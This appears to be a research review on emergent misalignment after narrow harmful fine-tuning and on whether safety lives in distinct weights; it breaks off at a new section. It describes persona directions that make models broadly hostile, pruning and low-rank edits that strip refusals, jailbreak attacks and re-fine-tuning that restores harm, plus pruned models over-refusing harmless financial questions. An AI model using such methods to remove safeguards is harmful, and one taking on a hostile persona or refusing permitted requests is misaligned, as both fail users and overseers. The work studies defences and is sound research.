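If a model's safety depends on a few sensitive directions, harmful fine-tunes on different subjects should move the model along the same ones. Researchers have found evidence of this, but mostly in activations rather than weights. Fine-tunes on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice shift a model's activations in similar ways, and adding such a shift to an untouched model can make it misaligned. It is less clear what the shared directions represent and how much different fine-tunes have in common.

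### Two accounts of breadth

Nadaf describes two explanations of why narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour broadly. One, the inference account, is that the model treats training data as evidence about who is writing. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned that authors' traits are correlated, so someone who gives reckless medical advice probably gives reckless financial advice too. Fine-tuning on fluent but harmful answers changes the model's representation of the author it is writing as. The model uses that representation on every subject, so its behaviour also changes on subjects outside the fine-tuning data.

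On the accumulation account, broad changes in behaviour are a by-product of optimisation. Gradients change whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also control unrelated behaviour. The account requires only this overlap, which the tangent kernel measures, and does not assume that the model represents an author.

The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment because, even if a model represents the author of its training data, it does so in shared weights that gradient descent still has to change. Experiments can test whether the spread of misalignment depends on what the data imply about the author or only on which weights the data use. The best early evidence for inference is the teaching control of Betley and colleagues, in which insecure code no longer misaligned GPT-4o once the request gave an innocent reason for it. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026),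 in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, also favour this account. They found that giving a model an explicit character caused stronger and more transferable misalignment than training it on incorrect answers, though they describe their evidence from inside the model as correlational.

A result from Askin and colleagues fits accumulation better. On a synthetic dataset, misalignment spread further across subjects when the aligned model was already good at the task. They suggest that a model may use the same computations across subjects for tasks it has learned well, so changing them for one subject changes them for all.

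### When one direction is enough

Turner and colleagues (2025) showed broad misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and with adapters as small as a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Broad misalignment therefore doesn't require many coordinated changes to the weights. A rank-1 adapter pushes along a single line, and the later layers can turn that push into hostile answers on many subjects.

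Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for that line in the activations. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones, and took the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the activations of an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing $v$ from several other misaligned fine-tunes made them more aligned, so those fine-tunes must have had something in common.

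Low rank may even encourage the effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks:

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.1% |

One hypothesis is that a small adapter has too little room to build a special-purpose solution for insecure code, so it lowers the loss by using a persona the model already has. In support of this, pushing the starting model's activations towards the persona tended to lower the loss on insecure code, whereas a random push had no effect. But the push towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, about 70% as steeply.

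A pure inference account has trouble explaining the table's results. Every row used the same data, and so the same evidence about the author, yet the outcome depended on the training method. The pattern is not general, though. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank. In the 32-billion model, the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower loss than the rank-1 adapters, so rank is not the only difference between them. Training all the weights does not always prevent misalignment either, since doing so on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

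### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI asked what such directions represent. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features that had risen most, and added each in turn to the original model's activations.

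Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. The most powerful, called the toxic persona feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the models tested, the change in this feature alone separated every misaligned fine-tune from the aligned ones.

Their explanation combines elements of both accounts. A model learns many personas during pre-training, and strengthening a malicious one lowers the training loss by making bad answers more probable, but also brings out the persona's other habits. Reinforcement learning experiments provide some support, because rewarding bad advice also caused broad misalignment, even though a score for each answer gives the model much less information than a worked example. After such training, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes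 mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

The other nine features show that misalignment involves more than one trait. Several concern sarcasm or satire, and different datasets strengthen different mixtures of features. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement.

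More openly harmful training data does not always cause more misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, 21.7% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous sports advice, although independent ratings ranked the three datasets in the opposite order for explicit harm. Wang and colleagues likewise found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. This is surprising if models treat training data as evidence about its author, because openly harmful data should then cause the most misalignment. But a cartoonishly bad answer may suggest a joker rather than a malicious expert. Wang and colleagues' grader also counted satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned.

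Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. Adding one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only a fifth of the features they picked by hand caused misalignment when added, though randomly chosen ones almost never did. The features that fine-tuning moved most were no more likely to cause it. Much of what fine-tuning does to the activations therefore seems unrelated to misalignment, as we would expect from the accumulation account.

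The same team searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. This result is consistent with the inference account, because a cruel answer in the assistant's place suggests what the assistant is like, whereas a villain story suggests only that its author writes stories. However, the second dataset differed in both its question-and-answer format and its machine-written phrasing, so either could be responsible.

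### Features that share space

A more geometric explanation involves superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) proposed that fine-tuning data causes emergent misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi's team also used this closeness to filter fine-tuning data.

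A simple version of the gradient argument shows why closeness could matter. Suppose that features $i$ and $j$ have directions $f_i$ and $f_j$ of length 1, and that the strength of feature $j$ in the activations $h$ is $f_j\cdot h$. If strengthening feature $i$ lowers the training loss, a gradient step on the activations moves them by some amount $\varepsilon f_i$. The strength of feature $j$ then changes by

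$$f_j\cdot(\varepsilon f_i) = \varepsilon\, f_i\cdot f_j.$$

If a feature for careless code and a feature for malice have a cosine similarity of 0.2, raising the first by 1 raises the second by 0.2, even if the training examples contain no malice. This is a simplification, because training changes weights rather than activations.

The mechanism belongs to the accumulation account, because the spread comes from how the model packs its features. But a model might also place two features close together because the traits occur together in its training text, and then their closeness would carry information about the people who wrote it. Drake and Eberstadt measured the distance between training data and misalignment directly and found that it only weakly predicted which datasets cause broad misalignment. The persona's effect on the training loss was a better predictor.

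### Extracting a persona before fine-tuning

Most of these directions come from models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning could have created them rather than drawn on directions that already existed. Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt, then ran the model over that answer twice. One run used a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and the other used one describing a writer who gives careful and helpful guidance. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Nadaf collected these differences for twelve questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept the four strongest directions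 per domain.

To compare two domains, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span their subspaces. The overlap is

$$\tfrac14\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|^2,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random subspaces.

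That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the persona prompts shared a sentence and the effects of almost any prompts would overlap more than random directions do. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead, such as formal and casual, the overlap between domains was even higher, at 0.801. However, only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, so the persona is mostly distinct from style. The persona also existed before the harmful fine-tuning, as the inference account requires. Nadaf did not test the model before its chat training, so that training may have created it.

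### What the first training step predicts

The insecure-code data and their teaching version allow a finer test of the two accounts because they contain the same code but imply different intents. For 75 groups of unrelated prompts, Nadaf measured how far the first training step on each dataset would raise the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The step on insecure code raised it more in 69% of the groups. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, and it favours the inference account.

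Implied intent, however, accounted for only about 0.0014 of the 0.019 cosine between the insecure-code step and the direction that raises misaligned answers. Harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine than insecure code, and insecure code with its answers shuffled among the requests had a higher one still, at 0.032. Most of the movement towards misaligned answers therefore does not come from implied bad intent, and Nadaf does not know what causes it.

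Nadaf also counts the overlap's existence before training as evidence for the inference account. But this does little to distinguish the two accounts, because under the accumulation account, the gradients for code and for hostile answers would also overlap from the start. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the more the activations on training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. This pattern fits shared machinery just as well.

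Across the prompt groups, the first step's predicted effect correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training produced, and this correlation was already present after 20 steps. But the first step mainly predicts which prompts are easy to move, since a first step on one dataset forecast the effects of training on the other nearly as well. The total weight changes of three finished, clearly misaligned models had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.004 with the same direction, lower than the cosine for the first step on harmless chat. Training must therefore move the weights mostly in other directions.

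### Removing and adding the persona

The strongest evidence that the persona causes misalignment comes from interventions on the activations. At three middle layers, Nadaf took up to four persona directions each, as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and replaced the activations by

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This removes whatever part of the activations lies in the persona subspace. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned. In a separate experiment, Nadaf left the model's weights alone and added the leading persona direction to its activations. A dose of 0.30 means a push as long as 30% of a typical activation vector.

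| Intervention | Misaligned answers, persona | Misaligned answers, random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed during fine-tuning (27.7% without removal) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed from a finished fine-tune (27.9% without removal) | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the untouched model, dose 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Added to the untouched model, dose 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Added to the untouched model, dose 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

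At the highest of these doses, 98% of the answers were still coherent, but at a dose of 0.50 fewer than 5% were, so the method works only within a narrow range of doses.

These results favour the inference account more clearly than any result from the first step. If breadth came from many small overlaps, removing a few directions chosen in advance should have left most of it. But the random control is weaker than it appears, because a random four-dimensional subspace contains less than a thousandth of the activations' squared length and the persona subspace contains much more. Nadaf may therefore partly have compared removing directions the model uses with removing directions it barely uses.

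The projection also stopped the model from giving bad advice in its own training domain, which it had done 90% of the time without the projection. This score came from the same alignment rating as the main result, so anything that made the answers more aligned would lower it. The model may have failed to learn to give bad advice in the first place, in which case the experiment shows how to prevent it from learning the behaviour rather than how to stop the behaviour from spreading. Nadaf also cannot rule out that the projection removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

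Removing the persona from a model after fine-tuning reduced its misalignment by only about a third. Either the model had learned other ways to produce the same behaviour, or removal works less well after training.

### Why the direction is hard to find in the weights

The same projection had almost no effect on misalignment when Nadaf applied it to the weight gradients. Nadaf removed the persona directions from the gradients of the matrices that write into the activations passed between layers, so that training could not change their output along those directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it. A third run, which kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions, reduced misalignment to 11.5%, but the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

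A small example shows how the filter can fail. Let $u$ be the persona direction and $v$ a direction perpendicular to it. Suppose a later layer, frozen during training, turns each unit of $v$ it receives into half a unit of $u$. Fine-tuning can then teach an earlier layer to write more $v$. The filter permits this change because it has no component along $u$, but the later layer turns the added $v$ into $u$, which strengthens the persona.

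A small weight change $\Delta$ shifts the activations by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of the activations' derivatives with respect to the weights. For one activation vector in this model, $J$ has 5,120 rows and about 14 billion columns, so many different weight changes produce the same shift. For example, if the strength of the persona is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, moving the weights by (1, 0) or by (0, 1) strengthens it equally, although the two moves are perpendicular. Fine-tunes can therefore shift the activations in similar ways even when their weight changes are not similar.

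The natural counterpart of $u$ in weight space is $J^\top u$, the gradient of $u\cdot h$. It depends on the input, and Nadaf did not compute it. Editing the finished weights along the persona directions also failed (see the section on repair).

Even where the persona direction shows up in the weights, it accounts for very little of the change. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, LoRA training on insecure code put 3.7 times as much of the weight change along their persona direction as expected by chance. The figure was 1.7 times for secure code, and 1.4 times for insecure code when they trained all the weights. With 5,120 dimensions, 3.7 times chance is about 0.07% of the squared length of the change. The signal disappeared when they used a persona direction extracted without any misaligned model.

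Nadaf also took eight directions from the updates of three finished harmful fine-tunes and measured the curvature along them. The measurements showed no flat direction, although the strongest form of the inference account predicts one, along which the model could change its persona with almost no effect on its predictions. The KL divergence from the original model grew with the square of the distance, as it did in random directions. The total curvature was about 7 times that of a random set, and a few of the eight directions accounted for most of it.

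This agrees with Springer and colleagues' idea that harmful updates reach unusually sensitive directions, though a factor of 7 is modest. The sensitivity may also have little to do with personas, because any successful fine-tune has to change the model's outputs, so its directions should be more sensitive than random ones. Nadaf did not measure the curvature of a harmless fine-tune for comparison, or whether these weight directions correspond to the persona subspace in the activations.

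### How much different fine-tunes share

The three finished fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice, shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. All three were trained on bad-advice datasets made by the same group, so they may be more alike than harmful fine-tunes in general.

Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. They rescaled the activations first, because a few directions vary a great deal on almost any text and make unrelated shifts look similar. After rescaling, the misalignment directions for code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs of datasets scored between 0.03 and 0.12. The cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84,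 so noise does not explain the low values between datasets. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction did not reduce it. On this evidence, the directions from harmful fine-tunes partly overlap, but each also has a large component of its own.

If bad data in several domains all points to the same bad author, spreading it across domains should strengthen that inference. Nadaf tested this by dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four domains. As a control, Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each domain's share and merged the four by adding them together. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128, compared with 116 for the merge. But a harmless four-domain mixture raised it by 115, so about 90% of the rise didn't depend on the data being bad. The merge was also a weak baseline, since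 it did worse than three of the four adapters it contained.

The advantage over the merge reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change in aligned answers. Training on the bad mixture produced misaligned written answers 27% of the time, compared with 1% for the harmless mixture, which confirms that bad content matters. But the bad mixture was not reliably worse than bad data from a single domain, which averaged 15%, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41%. These results are weak support for the inference account.

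All of Nadaf's results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, in which insecure code caused little misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, compared directions across four families of small models fine-tuned on insecure code. The paper measured how often the models' answers to questions unrelated to programming contained code. In three of the four families, subtracting the model's own direction lowered this rate much more than subtracting a random one. Subtracting a direction translated from another model sometimes lowered it too, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length lowered it about as much.

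## Whether safety has its own part of the weights

Many defences against harmful fine-tuning freeze, filter or restore a particular part of the weights, on the assumption that a model's safe conduct depends on that part and its other abilities mostly do not. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties such a region should have. Changing it should affect how the model answers harmful requests, the model's other abilities should stay the same, and researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they use to look for it.

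### Weights that refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for much else. Let $L$ be the loss on a set of refusals. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes this loss by about $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$, so they scored each weight by the average size of that change,

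$$\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

They computed the same score on ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 originally. Guessing would score about 0.38 on these tests, so a model that fell to 0.50 would lose more than a third of its margin over guessing.

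When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring refusal weights without first excluding the generally useful ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so refusal shares many weights with ordinary language use.

They got a similar result with directions instead of single weights. In each weight matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and removed only the parts perpendicular to the directions that mattered for ordinary instructions. One such edit left accuracy at 0.58, but the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests.

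*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later reached the same conclusion with a different search method, which trains an on-off switch for each component of a model. Switching off the set it found, 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability.

Freezing such weights did little to preserve refusal in Llama 2. Wei and colleagues held the highest-scoring refusal weights fixed while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary Alpaca instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

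| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the old refusal mechanism. Refusal in the current model can depend on weights that fine-tuning does not have to change. SafeSeek found a more hopeful result, in which freezing its safety components during later training for helpfulness preserved 96.5% of the model's safety. The two experiments used different models and chose the weights differently, so it is hard to say why their results disagree.

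Li and colleagues tested whether different data identify the same safety region. They ran each of four published search methods on ten sets of harmful requests and measured overlap as the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one. They couldn't reproduce the method that looks for whole layers. The other three mostly gave overlaps between 0.28 and 0.72. These fell sharply when they excluded generally useful components. For one setting of Wei and colleagues' score on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18.

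Li and colleagues conclude that either no well-defined safety region exists or current methods cannot find it reliably. But a ten-way overlap is a harsh measure. Suppose that ten regions of equal size each consist of a common core, making up a share $c$ of the region, and a remainder that no other region contains. The overlap is then

$$\frac{c}{c+10(1-c)},$$

which equals 0.18 when $c$ is about 0.69. So a low score is compatible with regions that have most of their weights in common, though it doesn't show that they do. Comparing the regions in pairs, or removing only the weights found in all ten, would be more informative.

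### The leading directions of safety updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own part of the weight changes that training produces. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they computed the alignment update, which is the difference between aligned and base weights that Yang and colleagues also used. They also made safety updates by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers.

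Singular value decomposition breaks each matrix of such an update into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the update's squared length they carry. Let the columns of $U_k$ be the top $k$ output directions, and let $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ be the projection onto them. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned models further, which gave a new update $\Delta$, and split it into

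$$P_k\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I-P_k)\Delta.$$

The first piece lies within the supposed safety subspace, and the second is what a defence would keep after filtering that subspace out. The energy-kept ratio,

$$\frac{\|P_k\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

measures how much of the new update lies in the subspace.

One set of updates came from training on 20,000 maths problems and another from training on 4,000 harmful answers. The harmful updates had no more of their energy in the subspace than the maths updates did, although they should have had more if the subspace were specific to safety. For both sets, the share of energy in the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions kept, and random subspaces gave the same result.

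The leading directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues measured usefulness by accuracy on school mathematics and harmfulness by a 1-to-5 rating of answers to AdvBench requests. The table shows roughly how much of fine-tuning's effect on each measure remained when they kept half the directions.

| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Added harm, top directions | Added harm, random |
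|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that any training changes the model more along the leading directions. The results support the claim that the same directions amplify both kinds of learning, but not quite that they amplify both equally. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harm than for maths. The maths shares are imprecise because they come from accuracies rounded to two decimals, but the pattern is consistent with a partial link between these directions and safety.

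A more practical test gave no sign of that link. The team fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. A defence that filters out these directions would therefore make the model less useful as well as less harmful, and would do slightly worse than one that filtered out random directions.

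Finally, they compared the leading directions of pairs of updates to see whether some other shared subspace might exist. They used the overlap measure that Nadaf used for persona subspaces, dividing by the size of the smaller subspace when the sizes differed. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. The alignment and harmful updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model, even though harmful fine-tuning partly undoes alignment. The largest overlap was often between the maths and harmful updates.

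This comparison is flawed because the maths and harmful runs both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. A shared starting point could raise the overlap by itself, but it doesn't explain every result. In the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the maths and safety updates, which started from different models.

Those safety updates may have added little safety. On the 1-to-5 scale, training on safe answers lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the official chat model scored 1.74. The results for the official aligned models are therefore more informative. Ponkshe and colleagues also found the same pattern when they repeated the weight experiments on a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method teaches a model to prefer one answer over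 another.

They claim that no stable linear subspace encodes safety alone. They do not deny that directions in the activations can control refusal in a particular model, as the persona directions control misalignment. Their tests cover only subspaces made from the largest parts of an update, which are not necessarily the important ones. If an update has singular values of 10, 5 and 0.1, the top two directions account for 99.99% of its squared length, but refusal could still depend on the third.

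### Weights that help a model produce harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, instead chose weights by their effect. They removed weights that help a model write a harmful answer once something has got past its refusals, which should make the model safer. Wei and colleagues had removed weights that support refusal, which makes a model more dangerous.

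They first collected harmful answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For every weight they then computed

$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is now the loss on the harmful answers. This is Wei and colleagues' score with the sign kept. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 scores −0.01, so setting it to zero raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answers less probable. With a gradient of +0.02, the same weight scores +0.01, and removing it makes them more probable. The unsigned score treats these two weights as equally important, although they have opposite effects.

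Orgad and colleagues zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also ranked high on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They used the unsigned score for the ordinary instructions because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They pruned only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

A classifier scored the pruned models' answers to held-out harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing and specific they were. In the hardest test, the model's refusals were disabled and the opening words of a harmful answer were written for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.67 on this test before pruning and 0.35 after. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.13, but the pruned 32-billion-parameter version still scored 0.46. The reduction was larger against many weaker attacks. For requests translated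 into other languages and combined with a well-known jailbreak prompt, pruning cut the score by over 99% in all three models.

Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge, because pruning the weights it selected for trivia damaged harmful answers at a similar rate. So the method doesn't produce an apparently separate region for every ability.

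The models' general ability remained largely intact on the standard tests, with the largest drop in instruction following. But pruning had a serious side effect that those tests did not detect. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, though often after an apology. The pruned weights are therefore not strictly specific to harm.

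Orgad and colleagues selected weights using requests from one category of harm, such as malware, after removing any requests that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Pruning those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in other categories, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped much more with each other than with the weights for trivia. These results partly meet Li and colleagues' requirement that different data lead to the same region.

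### How separation depends on training and size

Alignment training seems to create much of this separation. For several pairs of models, Orgad and colleagues measured how far harmfulness could be reduced without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than five percentage points. The attacker wrote the start of the model's answer but left refusals in place.

| Model family | Pretrained | After later training |
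|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |

The pretrained Qwen models are an exception, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to examples of refusal in the models' pre-training data. Part of the gain comes from pruned models refusing more often. To remove that part, the team disabled refusals. They also allowed a loss of ten points on trivia. In OLMo, pruning then reduced harmfulness by only 38.5% after supervised training on example answers, but by 94.1% after the DPO stage that followed. The reduction was 39.7% in Mistral, whose later training did not explicitly cover safety.

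So separating harmful answers from other abilities may take more than a few examples of refusal, though OLMo's training stages differed in too many ways to show that DPO itself was responsible. Separation also increased with model size in Qwen2.5. Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate harm from usefulness in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could in the 7-billion one, but with a significant loss of usefulness, and they got the best results with the 14- and 32-billion ones.

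### What fine-tuning restores

Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although they often refused to do so unless the researchers supplied the start of an answer. Fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

The recovery was incomplete. Some answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of harmful instructions but no usable content, and a second grader rated the pruned models' answers as less useful to an attacker. Pruning also partly protected the models from becoming harmful when fine-tuned on harmless data. After training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the pruned Llama scored 0.036 for harmfulness and the unpruned one 0.300. The gap was smaller for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 0.153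 with pruning and 0.224 without.

### Pruning against emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruning a model in advance could stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misalignment. They used 6,000 examples each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. For each subject, they proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples.
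2. They had this misaligned copy answer the other 1,000 prompts.
3. They used those answers to find the weights that supported the bad advice but were not important for ordinary instructions.
4. They removed those weights from the original model, then fine-tuned it on the 5,000 examples.

Bad answers about the training subject did not count as emergent misalignment. Pruning reduced the rate of emergent misalignment in every combination of model and subject. It also reduced the rate in most cases where the pruned weights came from one subject and the fine-tuning data from another. Pruning random weights did not help, and pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally. This fits the earlier evidence that complying with harmful requests and volunteering hostile answers are different problems.

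The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. The team gave the models the same 1,000 prompts that had guided the pruning, and a grader scored how strongly the answers showed the bad advice in the fine-tuning data. Models without fine-tuning scored at most 0.54 out of 10, while fine-tuned models scored high whether or not the team had pruned them. But when Nadaf removed the persona directions during training, the model also stopped giving bad advice in the subject it was trained on. The pruning experiment is therefore better evidence that one can limit the spread of a behaviour without preventing a model from learning it.

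The within-subject results probably overstate how well the method works, because Orgad and colleagues chose the amount of pruning that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment for that same subject. The transfer between subjects is more convincing, although all three datasets come from the same research group and consist of bad advice. The experiments did not include insecure code. Pruning also significantly lowered coding scores in one case, when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen was pruned with the sports data.

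### Whether the findings conflict

The results are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues selected directions by their size in an update and did not exclude those that ordinary tasks need. Wei and colleagues had already found that, without this exclusion, removing even the single most important refusal direction from each matrix cut accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38. When they excluded the directions that ordinary tasks need, they could remove refusal and keep accuracy at 0.58. Their edit was linear and low-rank, so it counts against the broad claim that no linear subspace can separate safety from usefulness.

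The methods also work at very different resolutions. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested would contain 40 output directions. Projecting an update onto it leaves 40 × 4,096, or 163,840, numbers free to vary. Orgad and colleagues pruned at most about 168 weights in an average matrix of that size. A projection on the output side can block a change to one of those weights only by blocking changes to its whole row of 4,096 weights. A small set of important weights could easily go unnoticed in the average effect of a subspace this large.

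Model size may explain some of the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues also had trouble separating harm from usefulness in models of that size.

Disagreement remains over what the evidence means for defences. Pruning shows that a finished model depends on certain weights, but designing a defence requires knowing which changes further training must make to produce harm. Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment and the recovery after 30 harmful examples both suggest that training can produce harm in other ways. The emergent-misalignment experiments are more encouraging, because pruning before fine-tuning still limited the effects of the fine-tuning. But nobody in those experiments was trying to restore the broad misalignment, as an attacker would.

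A fair test would compare the methods on the same models and data. Researchers could take Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tune each on maths mixed with harmful answers, and separately on narrow bad advice. Throughout training, they would block changes to one of four things:

- the leading directions of the alignment update
- directions chosen for their effect on harmful answers, after removing the parts that ordinary tasks need
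- individual weights chosen by the signed score, with the same subtraction
- random directions or weights

Each method should block the same number of independent changes, and the researchers should compare harmfulness and emergent misalignment at equal accuracy on the useful task. They should also choose the directions and weights using several separate datasets, to check that the result does not depend on any one dataset.

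If both sets chosen by effect beat the leading directions, the dispute is mainly about how to choose a region. If only the set of individual weights does, safety depends on a few scattered weights that low-rank projections are too coarse to isolate. Training should then continue until harmful behaviour returns. If it returns as quickly as it does when random weights are blocked, the region explains how the model currently works, but blocking it gives no lasting protection.

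## How well broad shifts can be predicted

No complete geometric theory yet predicts, before any fine-tuning, which behaviours will change and by how much. Betley and colleagues write in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* that they offer no general theory of how fine-tuning on a given narrow dataset will change a model. The overlap score of Springer and colleagues cannot forecast these changes because calculating it requires the finished weight change. Researchers can, however, measure many side effects at once and look for anything that predicts them.

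### Twenty-four traits and their side effects

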